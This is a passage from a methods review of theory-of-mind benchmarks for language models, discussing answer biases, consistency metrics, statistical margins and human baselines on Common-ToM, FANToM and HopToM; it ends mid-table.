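Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, are more pessimistic. They compared nine models on three tests. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, a broad test of mental states, but worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On Hi-ToM, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest.

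However, Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. At roughly four characters per token, that limit is a little over 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek R1's errors on Hi-ToM peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning may therefore come from models reaching the token limit before they could answer.

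It makes sense to run a test with reasoning on and off where the model allows it, especially as You and colleagues found that newer models did much better on HopToM's deepest questions with reasoning on. The two sets of scores need separate tables. *DialToM* prompts models for direct answers but lets reasoning models use their internal reasoning, so its comparisons mix the two conditions.

### Refusals, unreadable answers and a habit of saying no

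Some responses contain neither a yes nor a no. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must", with reasoning off or as low as possible. The smallest DeepSeek R1 model they tested gave no clear answer 61.5% of the time. Qwen3 4B did not follow the required format in up to 96% of its responses, so they restricted its output to the two permitted words. This restriction works for direct answers, but if a model is supposed to reason, it should apply only after the reasoning is finished.

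Whether a model refuses to answer can depend on the subject. Two of Huang's dilemmas, both about veterinary care, triggered refusals from some providers' models, and the study analysed them separately. An evaluator can count every missing answer as wrong in the main score, but should also report the number of missing answers and the accuracy on the rest, because a refusal to discuss someone's smoking, for example, isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the call.

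A preference for one answer is harder to notice. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" on yes-or-no datasets, as did *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which contrasts this with people's tendency to agree. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Their measure for detecting this is the floor:

floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

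Random guessing gives a floor of about 0.5, while always answering "no" gives zero, even on a test where most correct answers are "no". Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

Reversing a question to check a model's consistency can cause new errors because of the negative wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right when Hasan and colleagues used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 17.5% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". In everyday English, people often ask "Is it not correct that…?" when they expect agreement. Common-ToM's questions already contain negatives, which is a reason not to add more by reversing them.

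Swapping the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no" is a milder check, but Huang found that it catches only part of the bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias by the same measure (−0.08), but it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42), even when the answers were "A" and "B". Asking for reasoning changed these biases but didn't reliably remove them. Huang used moral dilemmas, which leave more room for bias than questions with a right answer, so the effects on Common-ToM may be smaller.

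Free-text answers avoid the words "yes" and "no". Huang had models state a decision in their own words and a second model classify it. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. For Common-ToM, an evaluator could ask what A thinks B believes about B's smoking, then compare the reply with the yes-or-no answers. But scores from different formats aren't interchangeable. When You and colleagues added seven answer options to HopToM's open-ended questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%.

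### A protocol to copy

The prompt below marks the time and says "at least possibly", so that "possibly" clearly includes "certainly".

```
Read this part of a phone call between A and B.
The turns are numbered.

{numbered turns, including those after the query point}

Think about the moment just after turn {n} and before
turn {n+1}. At that moment, is it the case that
{chain of believers} it is {certainly / at least possibly /
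certainly not} true that {proposition}?

End your response with a line that says only {yes or no}.
```

1. Use a new conversation for every question, and send the questions in random order.
2. Ask each question ten times at the same temperature, five times with "yes or no" in the last line and five with "no or yes". Take the majority answer and count a tie as undecided.
3. Run the test with reasoning on and off where possible. Leave plenty of room for output, and record any response that hits the limit.
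4. Count refusals, unreadable answers and ties as wrong in the main score, and report how often each occurs at each order.
5. Report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". Base the margins of error on propositions, not on the number of requests.
6. Repeat the questions about speakers who are waiting for a reply with the dialogue cut at the query point. Leave out any whose answer depends on a later turn.
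7. Save the exact model version, the date, the settings, the full prompts and the raw responses.

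## Measuring whether the answers agree with each other

Accuracy scores each answer separately, so it can't show whether a model's 18 answers at a query point fit together. Researchers call this consistency, but they use the word for at least three things: getting a whole group of questions right, avoiding answers that can't all be true, and giving the same answer again when only the wording, the format or the random sample changes. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model that always answers "no" never contradicts itself and never changes its answer, but it fails every group of questions that contains a "yes".

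### A formula for each

The all-correct rate is the share of question groups in which every answer matches the answer key:

all-correct rate = groups with every answer correct / all groups

One answer marked wrong fails the whole group, so the result depends heavily on how many questions the group contains and whether the answer key is correct.

The violation rate is the share of groups that contain a coherence violation, meaning a set of answers that can't all be right, whatever the speakers believe:

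violation rate = groups with a coherence violation / all groups

This needs no answer key, so researchers can calculate it even for calls that nobody has labelled.

Repeat agreement is the chance that two answers to the same question, picked at random from the repeats, are the same. If a model answers a question m times and says "yes" y times, then

repeat agreement = [y(y − 1) + (m − y)(m − y − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

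and the overall figure is the average over all questions. Ten identical answers give 1. Seven "yes" and three "no" give 48/90, or 0.53, which is hardly better than the 0.5 expected from flipping a coin. Taking the majority answer hides this, because seven out of ten and ten out of ten both count as "yes".

An evaluator can also separate the effect of wording from random noise by asking each question several times in each of two wordings. Suppose a model answers "yes" four times out of five to one wording and once out of five to the other. Pairs of answers to the same wording match 60% of the time, but pairs of answers to different wordings match only 32% of the time. Such a gap, averaged over many questions, would show that the wording matters.

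### Which answers can be right together

For each chain of believers, Common-ToM asks about three certainty levels, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. Only four of them make sense:

| Certainly true | Possibly true | Certainly not true | What the last believer in the chain thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | It is certainly true |
| no | yes | no | It may be true |
| no | no | yes | It is certainly false |
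| no | no | no | Nothing either way, as far as the answers show |

Under this answer key, a "yes" to "certainly" requires a "yes" to "possibly", and a "yes" to "certainly not" requires a "no" to both. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers break these rules and are coherence violations, assuming that nobody holds contradictory beliefs at the same moment. One of the four, "yes" to "certainly" and "no" to the other two levels, needs separate treatment because it may just reflect the everyday use of "possibly" to mean "possibly but not certainly".

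Random answers would be consistent half the time for one chain, but only one time in 64 for all six chains at a query point. A low violation rate is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although a model that always answers "no" would also have no violations.

No such rules connect the different orders of belief. Let s stand for "B smokes". At turn 116, when A has only just asked, B believes s (B_B s), but A doesn't believe that B believes it (B_A B_B s is false). Conversely, suppose B has quit, but a friend wrongly tells A that B has started again. A then believes that B believes s, but B doesn't believe s. So neither B_B s nor B_A B_B s implies the other.

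The same is true of third-order beliefs. If A finds B's cigarettes but pretends to believe that B has quit, then A believes that B believes that A believes B has quit, although A doesn't believe B has quit.

A model that answers "yes" to a question about beliefs at one order and "no" at another may be right both times. A measure that rewarded identical answers at every order would penalize correct answers when one speaker is waiting for a reply. Questions about knowledge are different because nobody can know something false, so if A knows that B knows something, B does know it.

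Some regularities in the answer key are not rules of logic. The printed rules use A's own certainty to decide whether A thinks B is certain, so an evaluator who derived consistency constraints from the key would mistake a sensible pair of answers for a contradiction.

There is also a constraint between turns: an answer should change only if the first believer's state changed. B knew about the smoking all along, so the three first-order answers about B should be the same at turns 116 and 117. The corresponding measure is

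unwarranted change rate = answers that changed / answers about an unchanged state

Checking this requires a label or a human judgment that the state did not change. First-order questions are the safest, because Common-ToM's single common-ground label can miss a change in a higher-order belief. An evaluator could also repeat all 18 questions at turn 119, where no label changes. Every answer should match the one given at turn 117.

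### Scoring an answer sheet

At turn 117, after B has said "No. I am smoking", the correct answers for every chain are "no" to "certainly", "no" to "possibly" and "yes" to "certainly not". Here are some invented answers from a model that gets all 18 questions twice, with the answers in that order:

| Chain of believers | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| A | no, no, yes | no, no, yes |
| B | no, no, yes | no, no, yes |
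| A → B | no, no, yes | no, no, no |
| B → A | no, no, no | no, no, yes |
| A → B → A | no, yes, yes | no, no, yes |
| B → A → B | no, no, no | no, yes, no |

The scores in the next table are based on the first set of answers. The second set is used only to measure repeat agreement. The last column shows what a model would score if it always answered "no".

| Measure | Invented model | Always "no" |
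|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15 of 18 (83%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| All-correct rate, one group of 18 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All-correct rate, one group per chain | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All-correct rate, one group per first believer and certainty level | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Violation rate | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Repeat agreement | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The all-correct rate for the same answers is zero, a half or two-thirds, depending on how the evaluator groups the questions. When each group contains the three orders for one first believer and one certainty level, the invented model does no better than a model that always answers "no".

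The only violation is in A → B → A, where the model labels the proposition both possibly true and certainly not true. The mistakes in B → A and B → A → B are consistent with each other, because both answers would be right if B hadn't answered yet. The model may have based these answers on the wrong turn. The all-correct rate doesn't distinguish these mistakes from the contradiction.

Accuracy is also 15 out of 18 the second time, even though four answers have changed.

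### What Common-ToM's figures mean

Soubki and colleagues measured agreement for Mistral-7B with and without fine-tuning, which here means extra training on the questions and answers from the other three calls. Accuracy rose only slightly, but the other figures changed dramatically:

| Measure | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| All-correct rate | 20% | 61% |
| Correlation of first- and second-order accuracy | 0.43 | 0.90 |
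| Correlation of first- and third-order accuracy | 0.20 | 0.93 |

For the correlations, let x_j be the share of first-order questions about proposition j that the model gets right, and y_j the share for a higher order. The usual formula is

r = Σ(x_j − x̄)(y_j − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_j − x̄)² · Σ(y_j − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value near 1 means that the propositions the model handles well at first order are also the ones it handles well at the higher order.

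Soubki and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot model behaves very differently from the fine-tuned model and from people, even when its answers are correct. The zero-shot figures come from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, but the fine-tuning started from the base model, so the comparison isn't strictly of the same model before and after fine-tuning.

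A bigger problem is that they describe a group as all the questions for a proposition but don't give its size. If a model's errors are independent, it gets a group of n questions right with probability aⁿ, where a is its accuracy. The size of the group then makes an enormous difference:

| Assumed groups | Expected at 60.6% accuracy | Expected at 64.0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions | 22% | 26% |
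| 18 questions | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Query points as they appear in the dataset | 28% | 31% |
| Reported all-correct rate | 20% | 61% |

The third row accounts for Common-ToM's 10% sampling. If the sampling kept or dropped each question independently, the whole dataset would have the 319 complete query points and about 770 others with an average of two questions each. A model is much more likely to answer every question correctly when the group is small.

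Interpreting the zero-shot figure of 20% therefore requires knowing the group size. The figure is about what independent errors would produce with groups of three, but more than a thousand times what they would produce with groups of 18.

The fine-tuned model's all-correct rate is well above the expected rate in every row, so its errors do seem to cluster. They cluster almost as much as they can. If the groups are equal in size, the all-correct rate can't exceed the accuracy, because every answer in a fully correct group counts toward the accuracy. Fully correct groups would account for 61 of the 64 percentage points of accuracy, leaving three points for the other 39% of groups. Only about 8% of the answers in those groups would be right.

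A model can achieve this without any nested reasoning, because the three orders have the same correct answer in 1,788 of the 1,914 complete groups, each of which covers one first believer and one certainty level. A model that got 64% of the first-order questions right and repeated each answer at second and third order would get about 60% of these groups entirely right, close to the reported 61%. Its correlations would be close to 1.

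Even a model that always answered "no" would get 57% of the groups entirely right, with an accuracy of about 60%. This is another reason not to conclude much from the 61% figure, at least if the groups were of this kind.

Fine-tuning may still have taught the model something about the speakers, but it may also have taught it that the order rarely matters, since that is also true of the training calls. The 126 groups in which the orders have different answers could help settle this, because both shortcuts just described score zero on them. Anyone reporting an all-correct rate should also give the group size, the rate expected from independent errors, and the rate for a respondent who gives every order the same answer.

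### FANToM and its 2026 rerun

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built their test around groups of questions that depend on the same piece of reasoning. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the conversation and answers six types of question:

- What breed does Kailey think the dog is? The model answers in its own words.
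- The same question, with two answers to choose from.
- Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model lists everyone.
- Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever? The model again lists everyone.
- Could this person say what breed the dog is? The model answers yes or no for each character.
- Does this person know that the dog is a golden retriever? The model again answers yes or no for each character.

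All six types of question depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. The strictest measure, "All*", requires correct answers to all six. The "All" measure leaves out the question that the model answers in its own words, so that researchers can compare models with people.

GPT-4's "All" score in June 2023 was 12.3%, compared with 87.5% for people. Its score rose to 26.6% when Kim and colleagues asked it to think step by step. When they tested the same named version again in October, the two GPT-4 scores had fallen to 4.1% and 14.8%, which is a good reason to record the date of every run.

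Multiplying the scores for the three parts of the measure shows how often a respondent would get everything right if errors in the different parts were independent:

| Respondent | Belief, two options | All "could say" questions | All "knows" questions | "All", if independent | "All", actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answers | 73.3% | 28.6% | 29.0% | 6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 80.6% | 40.2% | 57.7% | 19% | 26.6% |
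| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 93.4% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 28% | 53.7% |
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 77% | 87.5% |

All scores were higher than independent errors would predict. The much smaller Flan-T5-XL had the most tightly clustered errors. Its score of 53.7% was close to the maximum possible, 54.4%, which was its accuracy on one of the parts. Mistral-7B had the same pattern on Common-ToM after fine-tuning, so tightly clustered errors may reflect training more than understanding.

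GPT-4's low score comes in large part from the lists. It chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, but only 37.8% of its lists of who could name the breed were right. Each list is itself all-or-nothing, because leaving out one person makes it wrong.

The human score of 87.5% comes from only 32 sets, divided among eleven students with one person answering each set. They got 28 sets right, and with a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for anyone who had already made the lists. That is probably true of people, but models had to answer nearly eight of these extra questions for each fact, and any mistake would fail the set.

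Kim and colleagues also measured whether a model's answers agreed with each other, without using the answer key. If Sally could say what breed the dog is, she must know that it is a golden retriever, and vice versa, so a model's answers to questions about her should match. GPT-4's answers matched for 66.8% of characters and were all correct for 53.2%, so for at least 13.6% of characters its answers matched but at least one was wrong.

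Models have improved a great deal since then. In a 2026 rerun on 174 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the "All" measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The rerun compared these results with GPT-4's 12.3%, although the 26.6% from step-by-step prompting may be a fairer baseline if the newer models reasoned before answering. The rerun also used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to grade the answers instead of the original rules for matching words and comparing texts. Some of the improvement could come from this change, and the only way to check is to regrade the old answers with the new method.

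Some of the remaining errors are clear. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterward. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about the volunteering.

Others are debatable. In another conversation, Cash listens as Tatianna explains how she used her difficulties to help others and Jada replies that she turned a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 lost marks for requiring a more explicit sign that this had affected Cash's beliefs. Cash may not have accepted the claim, so this requirement seems at least partly reasonable.

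In a third case, the answer key may be wrong. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The conversation is badly written, but the model's answer seems the better reading of it.

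Even a few questions with doubtful answers can affect many sets. If 2% of the questions had a doubtful answer and they were scattered at random, about a fifth of all sets of 12 questions would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster, since the confusion over Nina could affect several questions about the same conversation. A model that answered all of those questions on the assumption that Collin mistook her for Elena would fail the set, even though its answers agreed with each other.

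### Changing the wording or the language

Models often change their answers in response to changes that shouldn't matter. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether ten models could acknowledge a user's belief when it was introduced with any of 18 expressions, such as "I vaguely remember". The truth of the belief shouldn't matter, because the question is only what the user believes. But accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true information than for false information with "I vaguely remember", and 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt".

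These expressions aren't interchangeable, since doubting something is nearly the opposite of remembering it. Comparing true and false information with the same expression is more informative. Models that checked the facts in their reasoning did worse on false information than those that didn't, and adding a single instruction could reverse the failure. This suggests comparing Common-ToM's true propositions with its false ones, such as "B is now not smoking".

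Translating a story should not change what its characters believe, so a model's answers should stay the same across languages. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 300 stories and conversations from each of three existing tests, including FANToM, in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. GPT-4o made the first translations, and three people per language corrected them. Labels like "Person 1" replaced the characters' English names. The paper tested ten models and checked whether each one gave the same answer in every language.

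The models' answers were much more consistent on factual questions, such as where an object really is, than on questions about what someone believes. Larger models were more consistent on facts but not necessarily on beliefs. Chan and colleagues conclude that the models understand all five languages but lack a robust ability to reason about beliefs across them.

Accuracy may explain part of that difference. On a two-option question, a model that is right 95% of the time in each of two languages must give the same answer in both at least 90% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the answers could match as little as 20% of the time, and would match 52% of the time if the errors were independent. A fair comparison would measure whether belief answers agree less than expected at their level of accuracy. But Chan and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency were strongly related for facts and not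 for beliefs, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

A model can get similar scores in different languages without giving the same answers. Qwen 2.5 72B scored about 45% in all five languages on the FANToM material, but it could have missed the same questions every time or different ones in each language. DeepSeek R1 was much more accurate, but its score varied from 75.5% in English to 84.3% in Chinese, so at least some of its answers must have differed between the two languages.

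### Whether models should be expected to be consistent

A more basic objection is that tests like these borrow an assumption from human psychology. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption leaves most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken". When a person correctly predicts what someone else will do, we assume they will use the prediction in deciding what to do themselves, so we can learn a lot about them from a few questions. Language models don't reliably reason in the same way from one question to the next, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of what they will do elsewhere.

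The paper distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behavior, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between them the "knowing-doing gap".

Riemer and colleagues show the gap between predicting an opponent's move and playing well against it. Each model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win is worth one point, a tie nothing and a loss minus one. They measured how often each model predicted the opponent's move, and how many points per round it fell short of perfect play. Random play falls short by one point per round on average.

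| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played no better than chance. The version of DeepSeek R1 tested played very well despite predicting badly, though it did much worse against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's. Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round when the prompt included the opponent's actual next move.

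These are old models, and the prediction scores may overstate their ability. The 97% figures come from prompts that let the model continue a record of the game, and a model can write "rock" after a long row of "rock" without understanding the opponent. When the researchers gave Mixtral the same task as a question, only 59.6% of its predictions were right. Some of the gap between predicting and playing may therefore come from the difference between the two kinds of prompt. But that also supports the general point, since a person's understanding of such a simple opponent wouldn't depend on how the question was asked.

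Researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent instead of assuming that they are. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, without requiring the model to think as people do. They described a character, Jason, who can take fruit from a nearby box or a basket about 50 steps away, and varied what he likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open. In the reverse task, it was given his choice and inferred his beliefs, his desires or both.

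If a model has one theory of how Jason's mind works, its answers on the two tasks should agree. Suppose it is shown Jason walking to the basket and infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box contains only apples. Given those beliefs and desires, it should then predict that he will walk to the basket. A model could pass this test even if its theory were nothing like a human one. GPT-4o often failed, and its answers also changed when the researchers replaced the containers with two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Its predictions of the character's actions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, although the situations were logically equivalent. Its inferences about beliefs were more consistent across the settings (0.78) than its inferences about desires (0.18).

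The study tested only one model, in November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues also expected near-perfect agreement, and it would help to know how close people come to that on the same tasks.

This reply seems to me to answer half of the objection.

A single accuracy score rests on the assumption that Riemer and colleagues criticize, but a test with many linked questions can check that assumption. Riemer and colleagues cite FANToM's finding about inconsistent answers as similar in spirit to their own. However, linked questions can't show whether a model would act on its answers.

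Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough for some purposes, such as advising a person who makes the decision. For a model that takes part in conversations, an evaluator could also test whether it uses its predictions. The evaluator would tell the model that B smokes, show it the call up to A's question at turn 116, and ask it to write B's honest reply. If the model has just answered that A doesn't know about the smoking, the reply should tell A about it as new information.

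## How models compare with human annotators

People did better than every language model Soubki and colleagues tried on Common-ToM, but the human score comes from two graduate students and 60 questions. Later studies differ on whether people or models do better, partly because their human participants did very different tasks.

### The Common-ToM scores

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered all 2,104 questions about the test call zero-shot. The table gives the percentage they got right:

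| | First order | Second order | Third order | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 57.0 |

These models are from 2023, so their scores are out of date. The scores were also low. Always answering "no" would score 54.1%. GPT-4 scored only nine points higher, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly below that baseline on third-order beliefs.

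Nobody seems to have published a Common-ToM score for a newer large model. Wizwand's *Theory of Mind Reasoning on COMMON-TOM 1.0 (test)*, a leaderboard page, lists only results from the 2024 paper. The only later results, from Soubki and Rambow, are for the small models they trained on the questions.

Other tests give conflicting evidence about how well a newer model would do on Common-ToM. In *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, the 2026 rerun of FANToM, newer models did far better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) compared GPT-4 with the much newer GPT-5.4 on 100 computer-generated stories of 100 events each, and their scores on the theory-of-mind questions differed by only 9%. Running Common-ToM again would be better than guessing, and would take about 21,000 short requests if every test question were asked ten times.

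### Two students and 60 questions

Each student answered 30 questions from the test call, ten at each order, and Soubki and colleagues pooled the answers. A 95% interval shows how far a score from such a small sample could be from the true figure. For a share p of n answers, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Order | Correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
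|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Second | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Third | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| All | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |

The overall gap between models and humans remains, since all three models scored below 68%. The gaps at individual orders are much less certain. GPT-4's score is within the human interval at every order. GPT-3.5 scored below the interval at every order, but by only about a tenth of a point at third order.

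The human annotators answered two fewer questions correctly out of 20 at third order than at first. Soubki and colleagues point out that this decline matches earlier research on people, and it may well be real, but this sample is too small to show that. They also say the models' scores fall less steeply than people's, which would take even more data to establish. With about 700 questions per order, and if the questions are independent, GPT-4's drop of 3.4 points is within the range of chance and GPT-3.5's drop of 7.7 points is outside it.

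The questions aren't independent, though. There are enough of them to fill about 117 query points with 18 questions each, and a model that misreads one exchange can get many of the questions about it wrong. The usual correction is to divide the number of questions by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per query point, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on questions from the same point. Nobody has reported ρ for GPT-4, but it's easy to see how much it could matter:

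| ρ | Equivalent number of independent questions | Margin on GPT-4's 63.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,104 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.3 | 345 | ±5.1 points |
| 1 | 117 | ±8.7 points |

Even with ρ at 1, people score between 3 and 30 points higher than GPT-4. The ranking of the models is less certain, because GPT-4's 2.8-point lead over Mistral could be due to chance even if every question were independent.

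None of these margins accounts for differences between calls. If the test call is unusually easy for outsiders to follow, sampling more questions from it won't reveal this.

Soubki and colleagues describe the students as experts in the field, so they may have done better than most people would. Their only instruction was to answer as best they could, and the paper doesn't report whether they saw the same eleven turns as the models or were shown which turn the question was about. If the students had that information and the models didn't, part of the gap comes from the instructions.

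On the other hand, 80% may understate how well the students understood the call. A respondent who read "possibly" in its everyday sense would get about nine questions wrong in a sample of 60, so this reading could account for most of the students' twelve mistakes. Publishing the twelve wrong answers would show whether it does.

### Sizing a better human baseline

A larger baseline needs more people as well as more questions. If one of the two students happened to be unusually careful, half of the human score would reflect that. The margin on average human accuracy is roughly

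margin = 1.96 × √(V_people/P + V_questions/Q + V_rest/N)

where P is the number of people, Q the number of different questions and N the total number of answers. The three V terms are the parts of the variance that come from differences between people, differences between questions, and everything else.

The true values are unknown, but assumed values can help with planning. If average accuracy is 80%, the total variance is 0.16. If people's accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, differences between people account for 0.0064 of that total. If differences in difficulty between questions account for another 30% (0.048), 0.1056 is left for all other sources of variance.

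| Design | People | Different questions | Answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 baseline | 2 | 60 | 60 | ±15 points |
| 60 questions each, no overlap | 25 | 1,500 | 1,500 | ±3.7 points |
| 60 questions each, five people per question | 25 | 300 | 1,500 | ±4.3 points |

Under these assumptions, the 2024 human score is less precise than the simple interval suggests. The 16.6-point gap between people and GPT-4 is only slightly larger than the margin of error, and including the uncertainty in GPT-4's own score could make the margin larger than the gap.

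The design with overlap is the better choice, although it looks slightly worse than the one without. Common-ToM has only 319 complete query points, too few for 1,500 unrelated questions, so the margin of 3.7 points is too optimistic. An evaluator who uses all four calls can take 300 questions from 300 different query points, which is fair as long as the models haven't trained on any of the calls. The margin at each order would be about ±6 points.

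Having several people answer the same question also gives information that an average score can't. If five people answer a question and all disagree with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. If they split three to two, the transcript may not determine the answer, and a model shouldn't lose much credit for choosing the less popular one. The models should answer the same 300 questions as the people, so that hard questions lower both scores.

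This sample would measure accuracy but not consistency, because no annotator would see related questions. To measure consistency, some annotators need to answer whole groups of questions, preferably including the 126 groups in which the correct answer changes with the order. Earlier questions may affect how they answer later ones, so these results belong in a separate table.

### HopToM's models and people

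The best recent evidence on deeper questions comes from the certified questions in HopToM. You and colleagues tested four models in September 2026, first with direct prompting, which means without extended reasoning. Each model answered 200 certified questions at each order:

| Percentage correct | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
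| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the four | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

Most of the models' decline happens between first and second order and between third and fourth. The 200 questions at each order come from only ten basic plots, so a few awkward plots could produce either drop.

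Models score much higher at fourth order when they can work through the question. Asking them to think step by step raised the mean to 39.3% on the story versions. With extended reasoning turned on, it reached 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Despite the low scores in the table, current models can often follow four nested beliefs, but not reliably, and usually not if they have to answer straight away.

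The format of the text made little difference. Averaged over the four models, direct prompting gave 39.7% on certified questions about the stories, which implies about 42% on the same questions about dialogue scripts. This suggests that writing a test as dialogue doesn't in itself make it harder. But HopToM's scripts include stage directions, so a model doesn't have to infer who noticed what from the conversation alone, as it would with a phone call.

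People got 33.3% of the certified questions right, compared with 40.7% for the four models under direct prompting. The people couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the full text available, so the difference doesn't show that the models are better at following beliefs.

The 20 participants came from an online survey panel in China. Each read the same three stories and typed answers to nine questions after each story, taking 24 minutes on average in total. They got 42% of the first-order questions wrong, even though these ask only what one character thinks. Adults don't normally have trouble with that, so many of the mistakes probably came from forgetting details or losing interest. Even when they were highly confident, participants were right only 45.4% of the time across all 27 questions.

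With three stories, there were only three different certified questions at each order. This may explain why people did so much worse at second order than at third, since one or two confusing questions would be enough to cause the gap.

A fairer comparison would keep the story on the screen and pay people for correct answers. Better conditions tripled people's accuracy in Wilson and colleagues' second experiment. Until someone runs such a comparison with HopToM, its human scores are useful mainly for comparing one kind of question with another.

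### Keeping track of beliefs during a search

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Katharine Kowalyshyn and Matthias Scheutz used recorded conversations from a search task. A "searcher" walks around a building looking for coloured boxes while a "director" elsewhere gives directions over an audio link. The director's map is partly wrong, so the two can easily end up with different beliefs.

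OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, a small Gemma model and two people annotated six dialogues from the words alone. For each of the 1,142 utterances, they recorded any change in what the searcher and director believed, and in what each thought the other believed. They also recorded goals, commitments and shared beliefs. The two people worked independently, then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the results with a reference record that people made while watching video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen.

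A language model acted as the judge and listed the differences between each record and the reference. These are its totals over the six dialogues:

| Type of difference | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported (the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it) | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| Contradiction | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Omission | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
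| Other false belief | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |

At first sight, people did worse than two of the three models. But the judging wasn't the same for everyone. Each model judged its own record, and Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked the differences listed for the first dialogue, they found that the judge was often wrong:

| Whose record | Judge | Differences listed | Correctly identified |
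|---|---|---|---|
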